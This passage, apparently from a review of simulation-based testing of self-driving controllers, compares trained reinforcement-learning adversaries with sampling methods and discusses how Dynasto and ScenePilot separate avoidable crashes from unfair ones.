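On the multi-lane road, the trained adversary found 31% more counterexamples per sample than cross-entropy sampling. But cross-entropy sampling ran more than three times as fast, so it found about two and a half times as many per hour. In the platoon, it found ten times as many per hour.

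Even these hourly figures may overstate the adversary's performance, because the paper doesn't report how long training took or whether the 1,000 samples include it. In *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a note on the same project, Chang (2026) writes that a robust agent needs millions of interactions with its environment. If training took a million steps and each run had 500, it would add 2,000 runs, or four hours. Cross-entropy sampling would find about 770 more counterexamples on the multi-lane road in that time. But if the samples include training, unsuccessful early runs lower the adversary's count, and the finished policy is better than the results in the table.

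Chang, Vargas and colleagues suggest that the template suited the platoon, where there is little to do except accelerate and brake. Their reward may also have limited the adversary, since it increases with driving forward fast until the run ends. That discourages the hard braking most likely to cause a pile-up behind.

The evidence for the adversary is stronger on the multi-lane road, where its crashes were more severe. The paper also claims that the adversary's counterexamples are more realistic, based on how far the driving departs from a normal driver's. In both scenarios, the difference in realism is much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The adversary did better on both coverage measures in the platoon, but its tests were less evenly spread on the multi-lane road.

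These results don't directly compare trained adversaries with bandits, because the team ran no bandit sampler. The vehicles under test were also rule-based, combining adaptive cruise control with MOBIL. A learned controller might have more weaknesses that depend on a precise sequence of events, which would favour trained adversaries, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

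It is easy to train an adversary that causes crashes, but much harder to train one whose crashes reveal a fault in the controller. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a lead car that drives backwards on a motorway. No cruise controller can stay safe behind it, so developers learn nothing about their controller from an adversary that does this.

Their 2023 reward makes rule-breaking unprofitable. Rank the adversary's rules by importance, let $\rho$ be robustness limited to between $-\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\max}$, and let $\psi$ be the requirement on the controller. The reward at the end of the run is intended to be

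$$R = \begin{cases} \rho(\neg\psi) & \text{if the adversary obeys every rule} \\ -M\rho_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ counts the most important broken rule and all rules ranked at or below it. With three strictly ranked rules and a limit of 10, breaking the top rule earns −30 and breaking the bottom one earns −10. An adversary that obeys all three earns between −10 and 10, with more for a worse failure by the controller.

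Legal driving can still be unfair to the controller being tested. For example, a car can stay under the speed limit, change lanes five metres ahead of another and brake immediately. The tester therefore also needs to know whether the controller had enough time and space to respond. Two methods from 2026 check this in different ways.

### Dynasto: did the adversary leave enough room?

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) classifies each crash as valid or invalid by what the adversary did before it. A crash is invalid if the adversary cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or if it was accelerating in the same lane behind the tested car. The method uses signal temporal logic rules to detect these events in the recorded run and counts every other collision as valid.

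For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\tau + 5$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $b = 5$ m/s² is the maximum braking of both, and $\tau = 0.2$ seconds is the follower's reaction time. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the adversary must be at least 10 metres ahead when it starts to brake. If the follower is doing 29 m/s and the adversary 20, the distance rises to about 55 metres.

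Ten metres at 90 km/h is far less than a careful human driver would leave, and it is enough only if the controller responds almost immediately and brakes fully. The team supports its short reaction time with a market-research article that gives a figure of about 0.1 seconds for automated systems. The controllers under test also choose from a few fixed commands. If their "slower" command brakes more gently than 5 m/s², some of the valid crashes were unavoidable for them.

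The search has two steps. First, deep Q-learning trains an adversary to change lanes, speed up or slow down. The adversary earns a small reward for every moment it spends closer to the other car than the safe distance and 30 points for a valid crash, and it receives a small penalty for an invalid one. It starts each run 32 to 80 metres ahead of the other car, with both travelling at 25 m/s.

The second step replays the adversary's recorded actions from other starting positions, speeds, lanes and headings. A genetic algorithm chooses which recorded failure to replay and sets these starting values by combining and slightly changing the settings that have scored best so far. The adversary no longer reacts, but the tested controller does. This step again searches over parameters, and a bandit could do part of it by treating each recorded failure as an arm.

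Both controllers were trained with deep Q-learning in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator. One trained alongside a single ordinary car and the other alongside four defensive ones. Each method had 4,000 test runs, of which Dynasto used 3,000 to train the adversary and 1,000 for the genetic search. The team repeated every search at least ten times.

For both controllers, a genetic algorithm that chose fixed action sequences found more valid failures than either random actions or an earlier reinforcement learning adversary rewarded for every crash, valid or not. With the validity reward, the adversary found more valid failures than the genetic algorithm. Whether reinforcement learning outperformed a search over fixed sequences therefore depended on the reward.

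Humeniuk and colleagues report that adding the second step raised the number of valid failures by 60–70%, although the gain was about 78% in their detailed results for the second controller. For that controller, the genetic search found 31% more failures than replaying the recordings from random starts. Random starts alone would therefore have added about 36%, but that gain wasn't statistically clear. The genetic search found about 10% more failure modes than random starts, a difference that could be due to chance.

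To identify failure modes, Dynasto turns each run into a list of event codes, one per time step. In the list [0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999], the adversary cuts in (6), brakes in front of the controller (7) and causes a collision (999). The distance between two runs is the number of codes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one list into the other. A clustering algorithm then groups runs that are close together. This reduced about 200 distinct failures per controller to about 12 modes.

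The zeros can make the distance between runs misleading. Adding five zeros to the start of this list produces a distance of 5, although the same events happen in the same order. Replacing the cut-in with a zero produces a distance of only 1, although the list now describes a different kind of crash. The team tuned the clustering on about 100 hand-labelled runs, which may reduce the problem, but some of the 12 modes could still reflect timing more than cause.

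The team then watched recordings from the clusters and found faults that a developer could work on. The controllers changed lanes into a car beside them, cut in too close in front of another car, or failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. One controller moved out of the adversary's way and then turned back into it. The tests involved only two vehicles on a straight motorway, and the rules cover four of the 21 two-vehicle situations in ISO 34502, the standard they are based on.

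### ScenePilot: avoidable, but not by this controller

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for situations that are dangerous for the controller but physically possible to survive. It calculates two numbers at every moment of a run. The first is the risk that this particular controller will crash, estimated by a small neural network trained on earlier runs. The second, $\sigma$, measures whether braking or steering could still prevent a collision, and a negative value is meant to indicate that neither could.

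The physical score starts from the braking distance. For a faster car behind a slower one, with speeds $v_r$ and $v_f$ and maximum braking $a_r$ and $a_f$, the minimum gap is at least

$$\frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

and a second formula covers cars that would touch before they stop. The team allows the tested car 3 m/s² of braking and the other car 4. At 15 and 10 m/s, the minimum gap is then 25 metres. If the tested car could brake at 8 m/s², as many cars can on a dry road, the minimum would be about 3 metres. The supposed physical limit therefore depends heavily on the chosen braking strength. A low value errs on the side of rejecting crashes that a real car might have avoided.

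The full score also gives credit for steering and combines the longitudinal and sideways margins. If the published formula is read literally, the score is negative whenever a car is directly ahead, even one 100 metres away and travelling at the same speed, because there is no sideways clearance. This is a serious gap in the formula, though the code presumably treats this case separately.

During training, the adversary usually tries to raise the predicted risk. When $\sigma$ falls below a threshold, or is about to, training instead favours actions that increase $\sigma$. The threshold cycles through eight levels from 0 to 0.35, so the adversary trains both near the physical limit and further from it. In the team's training runs, collisions became less frequent as the required room for escape increased. They occurred in 38% of cases with thresholds up to 0.1, in 11% with thresholds between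 0.2 and 0.3, and in none at 0.35.

The main experiments used eight scenario families in CARLA, with ten routes each. For every route, the team trained an adversary for 3,000 runs against a controller trained with soft actor-critic, then kept the ten most dangerous runs. Each family therefore needed 30,000 training runs to produce 100 tests, which took about 15 hours with the ten routes in parallel on a server with two graphics cards. A 300-run bandit search uses a hundredth as many simulations.

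Ruan and colleagues replayed the tests on three learned controllers and compared them with tests from ChatScene, an earlier method that generates scenarios as program code. The average collision rate was 89.3% in ScenePilot's tests and 83.1% in ChatScene's. ScenePilot's rate was 12 percentage points higher on the controller used to train the adversary and 7 points higher on a second controller. On the third, the rates were almost equal (85.0% for ScenePilot and 85.6% for ChatScene). These rates come from the hardest tests, which the team selected, so they don't measure how often the controllers fail in general.

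The three controllers are also very limited, because each receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, how fast it is turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. In an unprotected left turn, these numbers don't include an oncoming car's speed or distance.

A separate experiment included controllers with much fuller information. The team generated 100 left-turn tests against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them on seven controllers. They used KING, a method that adjusts other vehicles' paths to cause a collision, for comparison.

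| Controller | Type | Collisions, KING | Collisions, ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Rule-based | 9% | 11% |
| BehaviorAgent | Rule-based | 77% | 77% |
| AIM-BEV | Learned, exact traffic data | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | Learned, raw sensor data | 4% | 16% |
| TD3 | Learned, four inputs | 20% | 57% |
| SAC | Learned, four inputs | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | Learned, four inputs | 96% | 88% |

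The type of controller evidently matters less than what it can observe. The two learned controllers with full information had far fewer collisions than the ones with four inputs or the rule-based BehaviorAgent. The result also helps show that the tests are valid. AIM-BEV got through 85% of ScenePilot's tests, so at least that share was survivable, though a controller can also survive by driving so slowly that it never meets the other car. By the same reasoning, all of KING's tests were survivable.

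The paper's check on validity is weaker. Its plots show fewer moments with a negative $\sigma$ in ScenePilot's tests than in ChatScene's, but ScenePilot trained its adversary to avoid those moments. ScenePilot leaves out the last 0.8 seconds before impact because every collision becomes unavoidable shortly before it happens. The count also doesn't show who caused the moments, since a controller that brakes too late can make a collision unavoidable just as an unfair cut-in can. Dynasto handles this better because it checks the distance when the adversary begins its manoeuvre.

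Retraining gives stronger evidence that the crashes were avoidable. The team trained the soft actor-critic controller further on generated scenarios, separately for each family, and tested it on two routes it hadn't trained on. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% after training on ScenePilot's scenarios and to 13.4% after training on ChatScene's. The test set mixed scenarios from different generators, so a controller with the same four inputs could learn to avoid most of these crashes, whichever method had produced them.

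Some of this improvement may come from choosing the best of several saved versions of the controller. The selection rule also accepted a version that completed little more than 30% of its route. Stopping early probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the overall score, which accounts for route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898.

### Unavoidable crashes in hand-written ranges

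A bandit sampler can't make a car drive backwards unless somebody writes that into the scenario. But values from reasonable ranges can combine into an impossible test. In the braking scenarios described at the beginning, both cars start at 10 to 30 m/s, with a gap of 10 to 60 metres. Suppose the tested car starts at 30 m/s, 10 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s. Even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it will close 25 metres on the other car before their speeds match. Unless it can steer away, it will crash before the lead car brakes.

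Such combinations are rare under random sampling. If the lead car never brakes, braking at 8 m/s² cannot prevent a crash in about 0.6% of the family. On the slipperiest road in the family, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the share is about 6%. An adaptive search makes these combinations much more common, because each unavoidable crash raises the scores for high speed, a slow lead car and a short gap, and the bandit then picks those buckets together more often.

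The requirement can also be impossible to meet, like the 5-metre rule for parallel parking in the 2021 competition entry. Every run then violates it, so a bandit counts every run as a success.

The tester should exclude the combination of a 30 m/s speed and a 10-metre gap rather than narrow either range, since each value belongs in useful tests. A "require" line in Scenic can apply a braking formula to reject impossible draws before the simulation starts, which takes almost no computing time. For a cut-in, the gap at the critical moment depends on how the controller has driven until then, so the check has to wait until the run is over. The bandit can then receive a reward only for valid failures, as Dynasto's adversary does.
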